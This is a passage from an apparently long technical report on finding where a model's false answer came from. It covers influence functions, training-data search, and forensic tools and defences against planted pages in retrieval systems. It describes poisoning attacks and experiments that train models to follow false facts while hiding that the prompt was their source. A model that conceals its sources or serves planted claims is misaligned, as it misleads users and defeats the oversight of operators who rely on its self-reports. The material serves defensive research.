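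The internal sign disappeared as well. For a new false fact in the block, the trained model's falsity count was 0.013, compared with 0.010 for a true fact. A separate lens fitted to the trained model gave much the same result, so it is unlikely that the sign disappeared only because training had made the original lens inaccurate. After two challenges, the trained model still stuck to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

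Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact and never named the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. Versions of three models trained this way followed 74–100% of false claims from two public datasets without citing the prompt. This training may have taught the models to hide the source without deepening their belief. Either way, an operator who relies on self-reports would not learn that the answer came from the prompt.

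The results were less complete in a larger model. After prompt-conditioned SDF, Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of new false facts, but no more than 20% of its answers both followed the false fact and avoided citing the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, the effect also depended on the labelled block. When false statements appeared elsewhere in the system prompt, the trained models' falsity count was 0.31–0.34, compared with 1.74 for the original model and 0.01 or less for the trained models when the statements were inside the block.

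An attacker who trains a model to favour a chosen website might use the same method to hide that source, although Sutradhar and Roger didn't test retrieved pages. A closed-book test should still show that the weights alone don't supply the date. When Sutradhar and Roger removed a false fact from the prompt, the trained model was no more likely than the original to assert it, with the training settings they chose.

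## Tracing a false answer to training documents

If an assistant answers 1931 with retrieval off, and nobody has edited its checkpoint, the operator will want to know which training documents the false date came from. Training data attribution estimates which training documents changed an output, and by how much. Some methods estimate each document's causal effect on the answer. Others search for documents that resemble the answer, which takes much less compute but may turn up documents that had no effect.

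### Retraining without a document

The ideal test, called leave-one-out retraining, is to remove one document, retrain the model from scratch and ask about the bridge. Let *f*(θ) be the log-probability that a model with weights θ gives to the answer 1931 when it has no retrieved documents. The document's effect is *f* after training with it minus *f* after training without it.

Nobody can afford to run this test on every training document. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for OLMo-2-32B, an open model, contains about 3.2 billion documents. Testing them all would take about 3.2 billion training runs.

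Measuring a training record's effect by retraining is possible on a small scale. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. About half of the copies were trained on any given record, so comparing those copies with the rest gave its average effect without a separate run for each record. This was feasible because the records were short and the model was already pretrained.

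### Estimating the effect from gradients

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining. The method comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Suppose training has found the weights θ\* that minimize *R*(θ), the average loss over *N* documents. Now give one document, *z*, a little extra weight, ε. The best weights become θ(ε), which minimize *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ), where *L* is the loss on that document. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

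∇*R*(θ(ε)) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

*H* (dθ/dε) + ∇*L*(*z*) = 0

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The weights therefore shift at the rate

dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

and, by the chain rule, the score for 1931 changes at the rate

*I*(*z*) = df/dε = −∇*f*ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

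A positive influence means that giving the document more weight makes 1931 more probable. Each document starts with a weight of 1/*N*, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/*N*, and the predicted change in *f* is −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights. Let *H* be a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5, and let ∇*f* = (1, 1).

| Document | Loss gradient | Weight shift, −*H*⁻¹∇*L* | Influence | Score if we ignore *H* |
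|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | (0, −0.5) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

Document B has a smaller gradient than A but twice the influence, because the loss is flatter in B's direction and a gradient of the same size moves the weights further there. A method that ignored curvature would rank A first. With 1,000 training documents, removing B would lower the log-probability of 1931 by about 0.001, which lowers the probability by about 0.1% of its value.

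The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum and that *H* has an inverse. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models usually violate both assumptions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the diagonal of *H* so that an inverse exists, but the result is not quite an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

### Approximations for large models

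The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers use several kinds of shortcut, often in combination:

- **EK-FAC** treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian as a product of two much smaller matrices, which are cheap to invert. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices have about 34 million entries in total, compared with 280 trillion for the full block. A further step corrects the scale of the approximation in each direction.
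- **Gradient projection** compresses each document's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. A random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which are what the influence formula needs. TRAK compresses gradients this way, while TrackStar and LoGra compress each layer's gradient matrix from both sides.
- **Low-rank methods** work with far fewer numbers. LESS and DataInf use gradients only for LoRA adapters, small matrices that developers can train in place of the full weights. LoRIF stores compressed gradients as products of thin matrices.

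*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to extend the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. The previous record was 300 million.

These methods are still slow compared with a text search. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) compared ways to find the training examples behind 66 counterfactual claims in a pool of 5,473. LESS placed 50% of the matching examples in its top 50 and took 43 minutes, while BM25, a standard keyword search, placed 35%. They then trained a small encoder to imitate gradient-based rankings. It placed 46% in under seven seconds, after about eight minutes of setup, but its accuracy dropped significantly on kinds of text it had not seen in training.

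### Searching the training text

An operator who has the training data can also search it for the words of the answer. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

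In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words. For the bridge, it might find the attacker's page, but it could equally find a page that reads "the plaque wrongly says the bridge opened in 1931", which contains the matching words but contradicts the claim. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

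Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after changing the names of variables and functions. OLMoTrace did best on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method, because each changed name broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared. A planted page that says the bridge "welcomed its first traffic in 1931" would be hard to match for the same reason.

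### Resemblance and responsibility

Researchers don't always distinguish between a document that states a claim and one that caused the model to repeat it. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as identifying the training examples that cause a model to generate a fact, but the benchmark it uses checks whether a method retrieves documents that express the fact. A page that states 1931 would count as a correct result even if it barely changed the weights.

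Even finding documents that state a claim is harder than it seems. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects, and continued pretraining nine models on them. They also included "anti-documents", which kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or altered the facts that answered the test questions. An anti-document about the bridge might describe its arches, builders and toll-house without giving the opening year.

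The researchers then asked the models about the articles and tried to trace each answer to its source. With plain questions, the best of eleven text-search methods placed a correct source in its top ten 55.7% of the time, and a ranker trained to reject anti-documents did so 77.2% of the time. With indirectly worded questions, these rates fell to 12.0% and 17.7%. The test was cleaner than a real investigation because the subjects were invented, so no other pages could have taught the models those facts. Even so, according to the paper, a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, not proof that it caused the answer.

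### Do influence scores find the right documents?

Influence functions are meant to measure causes, but Li, Zhao and colleagues found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that these methods often ranked the wrong examples first. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models, each with about 7 billion weights, on 20 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of harmless ones. They then checked how often the top-ranked training example for a harmful answer was also harmful, comparing three influence methods with representation similarity, which finds training examples that produce similar activations.

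| Harmful share of training examples | Top example harmful, influence methods | Top example harmful, representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5–95.0% | 97.5–100% |
| 25% | 7.5–52.5% | 97.5–98.3% |
| 8% | 0.1–21.2% | 96.0–97.7% |

An attacker's documents would make up far less than 8% of a real training set. Representation similarity was much better at finding one harmful example, but not at finding all of them. When harmful examples made up 8% of the training set, the 20 examples it ranked highest included 51% of the harmful ones for Llama and 16% for Mistral. An operator who deleted those 20 would leave many harmful examples in place.

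The paper offers three explanations. The first is that damping can make the inverse Hessian almost a multiple of the identity matrix, in which case the method just compares gradients, as in the last column of the two-weight example. The second is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has reached a minimum. The third is that weight changes don't track changes in behaviour, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance (0.13) but had very different effects on safety. This third argument is weaker, because the influence formula depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size, so two equal shifts in opposite directions would have opposite effects on *f*.

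The test is also limited because it treats the harmful examples as the correct answers. As a group, they clearly were responsible, since the Llama model complied with 90% of harmful requests after mixed training, compared with 0.5% after harmless training alone. But if any ten of the 20 would have been enough, each had little effect on its own, and a method that gave it a low score could be right. The researchers didn't test EK-FAC.

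Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models to check which facts depended on which text. They first trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on either 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text or 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. To test facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they then trained a second model after removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of the fact and many that mentioned only one. The model trained on the full text got 52 facts from the first collection and 261 from Wikipedia right that the filtered model didn't.

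For those facts, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one supported the right answer than a wrong one. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and for Wikipedia the figure was 26%. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France. A similar list for the bridge might consist mostly of sentences about the town or other events in 1931. If none of the top sentences gives the false date, the model may have produced it from such associations, and the operator may be looking for a planted page that doesn't exist.

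By the paper's figures, the full model trained on the first collection knew roughly 113 of the 601 facts for which it had enough evidence, so about 60 survived the filtering. The test was multiple-choice, which lets a model do well by favouring common answers. That would help less with an arbitrary false date, but the result shows that a model doesn't always need a sentence linking the two parts of a fact.

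Some documents also rank highly for almost any question. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, collected the ten most influential of 10,000 training examples for each question in a test set. For one small model, all the lists together contained only 30 different examples. An operator can check for this by ranking the same documents for an unrelated question, such as when the town hall opened, and discounting any that rank highly for both.

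### When the ranking changes between runs

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so a document can appear important in one run and irrelevant in the next. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, therefore define influence by how easily someone could tell models trained with a document from models trained without it. Let α be the share of "with" models that a test wrongly labels "without", and β the share of "without" models that it wrongly labels "with". When the results of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the influence is

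μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the test mislabels 16% of each group, μ is about 2, so the averages are two standard deviations apart. If it can do no better than guessing, μ is 0. To avoid hundreds of training runs, f-INE estimates μ from gradients saved at many points during a single run.

Panda and colleagues tested this on planted opinions. They added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden, and 50 about abortion, to a small set of instructions and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The model's answers about both subjects became more negative. In the Biden test, f-INE placed more than 60% of the biased examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random order. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between runs.

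That would be useful for a fine-tuning set of a thousand examples, where a person could read the top 200. A fifth of OLMo's training documents is about 640 million, so the same accuracy would be almost useless for finding a page in pretraining data.

### Deleting what the ranking finds

A more practical test of a ranking is to delete the top documents and train again. In a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee did this with a mixture of 6,000 documents of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. The researchers removed the 6,000 documents that each method ranked highest, then retrained:

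| How they chose the documents | Financial documents removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Another language model read each document | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the financial documents than the activation method did, yet the model retrained after its removals gave twice as many harmful answers. EK-FAC may have missed some of the most important documents, which an influence ranking should find first. Having a language model read every document worked best. That is feasible for 12,000 documents but not for billions, so an operator would first have to narrow the search to pages about the bridge.

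Deletion was less successful for broader habits. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and tried to remove habits such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% of examples rarely worked better than removing 10% at random, except for refusing harmful requests. They suspect that earlier training had already taught most of these habits. A reader who tried to replicate their work on bold formatting reported that changing the right examples did help, so the result may depend on the setup. If the model learned 1931 in pretraining, an operator who searches only the fine-tuning data could have a similar problem with the bridge.

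In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of changing the same influential examples: deleting them, doubling their weight and rewriting their responses. They used EK-FAC to select these examples, which made up 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The main tests measured whether models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting the responses had strong effects in the intended direction.

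The pattern was similar when they tested refusals of harmful requests in one 7-billion-weight model. The table gives its score on HarmBench, a safety test on which it scored 0.841 before any changes:

| Change | Examples ranked as most supportive of refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite them to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
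| Rewrite them to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples ranked as supportive did less harm than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight lowered the score when it should have raised it. The ranking therefore failed to predict the effects of deleting or reweighting examples, which influence functions are meant to approximate. It did identify examples where substituting new text had an unusually large effect. Replacing 1931 with 1913 in the planted documents might therefore work better than deleting them, but the experiment tested habits of answering learned in fine-tuning, not facts learned in pretraining.

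### Thousands of copies of one claim

An attacker who uses the comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied might leave hundreds or thousands of versions of the false date in the training data. Removing any one of them would then have almost no effect, just as when several retrieved pages make the same claim, so a leave-one-out test could miss them all.

Meeus and colleagues measured this effect in their 1,000 models. They created five versions of each of 100 records, differing by a single token, and compared them with 1,000 unique records:

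| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on the model's loss for that record | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the record's text (BLEU score) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The models reproduced the repeated records far more closely than the unique ones, but each copy had only about a third of the influence of a unique record. Based on the last row, if the top documents for 1931 have nearly equal scores and all make the same claim, they are probably copies, and the operator should test them as a group.

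Adding up the individual scores doesn't give the group's effect. In the experiments by Sutradhar and Roger, going from 100 documents per fact to 500 raised the belief rate by only 4 points, so removing 400 of the 500 would lower it by about 0.01 points per document. At that rate, removing the last 100 would lower the belief rate by only one more point, but it would actually remove nearly all of the belief.

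Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how documents combine. Let *F* be the model's loss on the answer 1931, which is −log *p*(1931), and let *u* be the sum of *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) over all the documents in the group. Removing the group changes *F* by approximately

(1/*N*)∇*F*ᵀ*u* + (1/2*N*²)*u*ᵀ*H*_F*u*

where *H*_F is the matrix of second derivatives of *F*. For *m* identical copies, the first term grows with *m* and the second with *m*². Suppose the first term is 0.001 for one copy and the second is 0.000002. For 1,000 copies, they become 1 and 2. If the model originally gave 1931 a probability of 0.90, adding up the individual scores would predict a fall to 0.33, while including the interaction would predict 0.045.

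On logistic regression and small neural networks, this correction matched the results of retraining much better than simple addition did. Heo and colleagues didn't test it on planted claims in a language model. Like any approximation based on small changes, the correction may also become inaccurate when the group is large enough to change the model's answer completely.

An operator with the training data can instead search for every document that states the false date, including paraphrases, and retrain without all of them. As a control, the operator should also retrain without an equal number of other documents about the town. If only the first removal eliminates 1931 from the model's answer, the documents stating that date were responsible as a group, though the test doesn't show which copies mattered most. Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the first planted document would take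 less compute, but the savings would be small if the documents were scattered throughout pretraining. Using a smaller model takes even less compute, though the results may not carry over to the full-sized one. Influence scores can also help a developer choose which documents to try to make a model unlearn.

### When the training data is private

Developers can run all of these tests on their own models, but most outsiders, such as a visitor who gets 1931 from a commercial assistant, don't have the necessary access. Text matching requires the full training data, which developers often keep private. Influence functions also require the model's weights, and f-INE requires checkpoints from the training run.

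An outsider can search public archives such as Common Crawl for the false date. A match shows that a crawler collected the page, but not that the page passed a developer's filters and entered the training data. Finding no match doesn't prove that the date was absent from the training data, because developers also run their own crawlers and buy private data. An outsider can also ask the model to complete a suspect article, a test that researchers have used on propaganda, but would need the developer's help to remove the article from the training data and see whether the answer changes.

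## Finding and blocking planted passages in a retrieval system

An operator who suspects a retrieved page can delete it in seconds and ask the question again to check whether that fixed the answer. Finding the planted page among millions is harder, because genuine pages about the bridge resemble it.

### From a complaint to the page

RAGForensics, the tracing method by Zhang and colleagues, starts with a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It then repeats these steps:

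1. The retriever fetches the *k* texts that best match the question.
2. A language model acting as a judge reads each text and decides whether it encourages the reported answer. Its instructions tell it to ignore whether that answer is true.
3. The system removes the texts that the judge flags and searches again, so lower-ranked texts move up.
4. The process ends when the judge has cleared *k* texts.

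Suppose *k* is 5 and an attacker has planted seven pages about the bridge. The first search might return five of them. Once those are deleted, the second search returns the other two and three honest pages. After those two are deleted as well, the third search returns five honest pages, and the process ends. An operator who deleted only the first five would have left two planted pages in the next search's results.

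The method needs read access to the whole collection, but it only sends queries to the retriever and the models, so it works with commercial retrievers and models. In tests with three attacks and three question sets, it wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of honest texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. When attackers who knew the method added the correct answer to their texts as a disguise, it still missed at most 4.7%.

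The judge flags passages that support the false answer, whether or not they were written maliciously. It should therefore also flag a local newspaper article that misprinted the date. Flagging that article helps the operator correct the answer but doesn't show that anyone attacked the system.

### Scoring each text's responsibility

Much of the same team later built RAGOrigin (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Who Taught the Lie?*), which relies less on a judge's opinion. The method first sets how far down the ranking to look. It divides the ranked texts into groups of *k*, gives the model one group at a time, and checks whether the model repeats the reported answer. The search stops once half of the groups tested so far have failed to reproduce that answer. If the first two groups produce 1931 and the next two don't, the search stops after four groups, or 20 texts when *k* is 5.

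Each text *u* in those groups then gets three scores:

- ES(*u*) is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question.
- SC(*u*) is the average log-probability of the question's tokens when a small open model has the text in its context.
- GC(*u*) is the average log-probability of the wrong answer's tokens when the model has both the text and the question.

The system converts each score to a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the group of candidates, then takes the mean:

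RS(*u*) = (ES′(*u*) + SC′(*u*) + GC′(*u*)) / 3

These invented values show why the third score matters:

| Text | ES′ | SC′ | GC′ | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page, 1931 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Archive's page, 1913 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Page about the town library | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

The archive's page matches the question almost as well as the planted one, but it makes 1931 less likely. Finally, a clustering algorithm splits the texts into two groups by RS, and the system flags the group with the higher average RS.

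Across nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of honest texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. Tracing one complaint took about two seconds on a machine with eight professional graphics cards. General-purpose tools that measure how much each text contributed to an answer did much worse, and one of them, ContextCite, wrongly flagged 24–36% of honest texts.

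These error rates apply to a short list of candidates, not the whole collection. On Natural Questions, a perplexity filter that flagged nothing classified about 57% of the texts correctly for PoisonedRAG's black-box attack, so about 43% were planted. With five planted texts per question, each list had six or seven clean ones. At a false positive rate of about 1% in that test, RAGOrigin would remove roughly one clean text for every 15 complaints.

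RAGOrigin always divides the texts into two groups, so it can mislabel some when they all belong in one. When the researchers limited the search to the top five texts, it missed 48% of PoisonedRAG's black-box texts, probably because all five were often planted and the algorithm still had to put some in the "honest" group. For the same reason, it may flag honest texts when nobody has planted anything.

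The paper also reports that, on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGForensics missed 54–87% of planted texts meant to make an assistant refuse to answer, apparently because instructions in the texts misled its judge. But on the same question sets it missed at most 1% of texts that planted a specific false answer. For a false bridge date, the two methods' performance is therefore much closer than the paper's headline comparison suggests.

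### When the page isn't to blame

Both methods include a check for errors that come from the model's training. RAGForensics asks the question again without the flagged texts, while RAGOrigin uses a closed-book test, in which the model answers without any retrieved texts. If the reported error recurs, both methods attribute it to the model. In a test with 100 errors from each question set, none caused by poisoning, RAGOrigin's check identified 97% of them.

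Both checks fail if the attacker also poisoned the weights, but RAGForensics would already have found the planted page. An operator who used RAGOrigin's check to decide whether to start tracing would get the false answer, 1931, from the closed-book test and might leave the page in the index. It is safer to trace the documents even when the model gives the false answer on its own.

A closed-book check can also wrongly suggest an attack. The model may answer correctly without retrieval but repeat an outdated answer from a legitimate page. The two answers then differ, as they could if someone had planted a false passage.

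A user can also make a false complaint. If someone reports the correct date, 1913, as an error, a tracing system will look for pages that support 1913 and may flag the archive's page. Zhang and colleagues call this a false-flag attack and recommend that a person review the complaint. Their method handles only single questions, not conversations in which earlier turns affect the answer.

### Finding the sentence

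Deleting a whole page is wasteful if the false date appears only in a reader's comment under an accurate newspaper article. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a method that finds the words within a passage that are responsible for the false answer. During normal use, the system saves every prompt and the position of each retrieved passage. After a complaint, it hides parts of the saved prompt and runs the model again.

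RAGCharacter first hides the wrong answer where it appears in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If the model still gives that answer, RAGCharacter hides up to five passages one at a time and picks the one whose removal weakens the answer most. It repeats this process with sentences and then phrases, and then shortens the chosen phrase by halves. If the error persists, it can repeat the whole search twice more.

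RAGCharacter doesn't need the model's weights. Its character-level F1 score, which is 1 when the method marks exactly the planted characters, averaged 0.86–0.98 across five attacks on Natural Questions and 0.69–0.96 on MS-MARCO. Cui and Liu's versions of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, adapted to mark shorter passages, scored 0.36–0.82 on Natural Questions with the four open models.

These scores cover only answers that matched a planted claim. On MS-MARCO, 27–48% of the open models' answers did not match any. GPT-5-mini declined to answer in at least 88% of cases across both question sets, so it produced few errors to trace.

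The shortcut also works better on explicit wording. A page that says the bridge "opened eighteen years after 1913" does not contain "1931", so the method would have to use the slower search. Claims spread across several passages are even harder to find. Cui and Liu point out that the result applies to the saved prompt. Removing the sentence may change which passages the retriever selects next time, so the operator should repeat the full search after the repair.

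### Screening passages before the model answers

TRACE, from June 2026, doesn't wait for a complaint. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for words that strongly influence the model and recur across the retrieved texts. The influence of a token with embedding *x*ᵢ is

Influence(*x*ᵢ) = ‖∇_{*x*ᵢ} log *P*(*y* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)‖₂

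Here *y* is a fixed opening to an answer, "Yes, the answer is:". The formula measures how much a small change to the token's embedding would change the probability of that opening. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that appear in enough documents.

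TRACE then repeats the calculation with each remaining phrase as *y*. If "1931" is a candidate, it looks for tokens that make the model more or less likely to produce 1931. It raises an alert if the same influential tokens appear in enough documents.

Two thresholds control TRACE's sensitivity: the number of documents that must share a phrase in the first stage and the number that must share an influential token in the second. With thresholds of 3 and 2, TRACE detected more than 90% of poisoned sets for nearly all of the six models. With thresholds of 4 and 4, its overall false alarm rate was 7.7%. These two results come from different settings, so they can't be combined to describe TRACE's performance. With thresholds of 4 and 3, TRACE detected 88.1% of poisoned sets and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean ones, averaged over three models.

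If 10 of 10,000 questions retrieved poisoned sets, TRACE at the 4-and-3 setting would catch about nine of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it for initial screening, followed by another check.

TRACE can also raise an alert when honest pages agree. On 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39.2%. For example, TRACE might flag the archive, a newspaper and the council if they all give 1913. Because the method depends on repetition, it was not tested on single planted pages and is a poor match for the newer attacks that use only one document.

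The four methods suit different situations:

| Method | When it runs | Access it needs | An important weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | After a complaint | Full collection; queries to the retriever and a judge model | Planted instructions can mislead the judge |
| RAGOrigin | After a complaint | Full collection; queries to the retriever and models; a small open model | May flag honest texts if nobody planted any |
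| RAGCharacter | After a complaint | Saved prompt; queries to the answering model | Works best when the passage states the wrong answer explicitly |
| TRACE | Before the answer | Gradients from the answering model, and so its weights | Can miss a single planted page |

### Keeping planted pages out

The simplest way to prevent planted passages is to limit who can add documents. A company can require an employee to approve every change to its private index, which would stop a stranger from adding a page about the bridge. This approval offers less protection if the company copies documents from Wikipedia or the open web, where the attacker can change the source instead. It also doesn't stop a dishonest administrator.

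Labels that show where each passage came from can help the model or a reader judge conflicting claims. But labels alone may not be enough, because Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse models' usual preference for government and newspaper sources. A duplicate filter could address this by counting copies of one page as a single source. It should compare claims as well as wording, because an attacker can paraphrase. It should also record which sources are independent, since three separate archives that agree on 1913 provide more evidence than one archive copied three times.

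Anomaly filters look for text with unusual statistical properties. A common version discards passages with high perplexity, on the theory that planted text reads unnaturally. Zhang and colleagues set one such filter's threshold just above the highest perplexity in a sample of 1,000 ordinary texts. It missed every text from PoisonedRAG's black-box attack on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, a threshold that wrongly flagged 18.1% of ordinary texts still missed 45.6% of the attack's texts. A language model had written the false claims, so they were often as fluent as ordinary pages.

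### Answering from one passage at a time

Unlike filters, RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) tries to produce a correct answer without identifying the planted passages. The model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and the system combines the answers using keywords that appear in enough of them. A persuasive false passage can't influence how the model reads an accurate one, because the model never sees the two together.

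RobustRAG's guarantee covers any text an attacker might write, provided that only a limited number of planted passages reach the model. A simple majority vote shows why. Suppose that without an attack, *n*₁ passages support the correct answer and *n*₂ support the most common wrong one. If *m* planted passages enter the top *k*, they add up to *m* votes for the wrong answer and may push out *m* passages that supported the correct one. The correct answer is certain to win only if

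*n*₁ − *m* > *n*₂ + *m*, or *m* < (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2

If all five passages support 1913, replacing two with planted pages still leaves three votes for 1913 against two for 1931. Replacing a third reverses the result. RobustRAG's keyword rule is more complicated, but it has the same problem when most of the passages are planted.

In practice, the limit can be lower than a majority of the retrieved passages, because many passages don't answer the question. If only two of the five give the bridge's opening year, *n*₁ is 2 and the formula gives no guarantee against even one planted page. Reading passages separately also takes more model calls and makes it harder to answer questions that require facts from several pages, such as who was mayor when the bridge opened.

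### How the defences compare

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences. The table gives results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG's black-box attack and the rewritten version of CorruptRAG. Each cell shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer, then how often it gave the correct one.

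| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 27% | 88% / 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% / 27% | 89% / 4% |
| Filter for unusually large embeddings | 61% / 27% | 89% / 4% |
| Rewording the question | 62% / 25% | 83% / 4% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% / 39% | 69% / 23% |
| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 62% / 37% |
| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 26% / 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 4% / 70% |

The two filters made almost no difference. AstuteRAG and InstructRAG, which change how the model uses the retrieved text, helped somewhat. They were much more effective against attacks that made the system refuse to answer.

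RobustRAG reduced the success of both attacks even though planted texts took nearly all of the five places, a situation its guarantee doesn't cover. But it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. TrustRAG combines filtering with changes to how the system answers. On this question set, it cut success rates to 3–6% for all seven attacks that planted a specific answer. Yet in the two cases above, about a quarter of its answers were neither the attacker's nor correct.

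Adding accurate documents that supported the correct answers also worked well. With the larger expansion of Natural Questions and no other defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 3% and CorruptRAG's from 88% to 20%. But on MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG still succeeded 44% of the time after the same kind of expansion. A town archive could make its correct date harder to displace by publishing several useful pages about the bridge, though a strict duplicate filter might undo some of the benefit.

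Systems that ranked texts by dot product were more vulnerable than those that used cosine similarity, especially when the attacker knew the retriever's weights. A longer embedding vector can increase the dot product, which gives the attacker another way to raise a page's rank.

The benchmark dates from May 2025, before the disguised attacks that Jung and colleagues tested. Even the most effective defence in their tests let CamoDocs succeed more often than PoisonedRAG, so results against PoisonedRAG can overstate how well a defence stops attacks designed to avoid filters. The two studies used different models and settings, so they don't show how TrustRAG's 3–6% would change.

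### Using dates to reject old information

Outdated pages need a different defence because they were true when written. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker, which reorders the search results before the model reads them. It ranks documents by relevance, recency and signs that newer guidance has replaced them. With accurate dates, it lowered by 4.6–10.0 percentage points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned.

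Showing the dates to the model is less effective. For 50 pieces of official guidance, the researchers kept the document and question the same but changed the date on which the model had to answer, so that the guidance either still applied or had expired. Models changed their answers only slightly when they had to work out from the dates whether the guidance still applied. If the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the limit was given in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

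An operator could store an expiry date with each document, where one exists, alongside its publication date. This would help with a question about the town's mayor, but not with one about the year a bridge opened, because that fact doesn't expire.

Favouring recent documents could help an attacker. AuthChain's planted texts cite a recent date, and CorruptRAG presents the correct answer as outdated. A re-ranker that used those claims might rank the false page above the archive's older one. The operator should take dates from a trusted source, such as its own record of when its crawler first found the page, and require independent evidence before treating an old fact as replaced.

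### What deletion leaves behind

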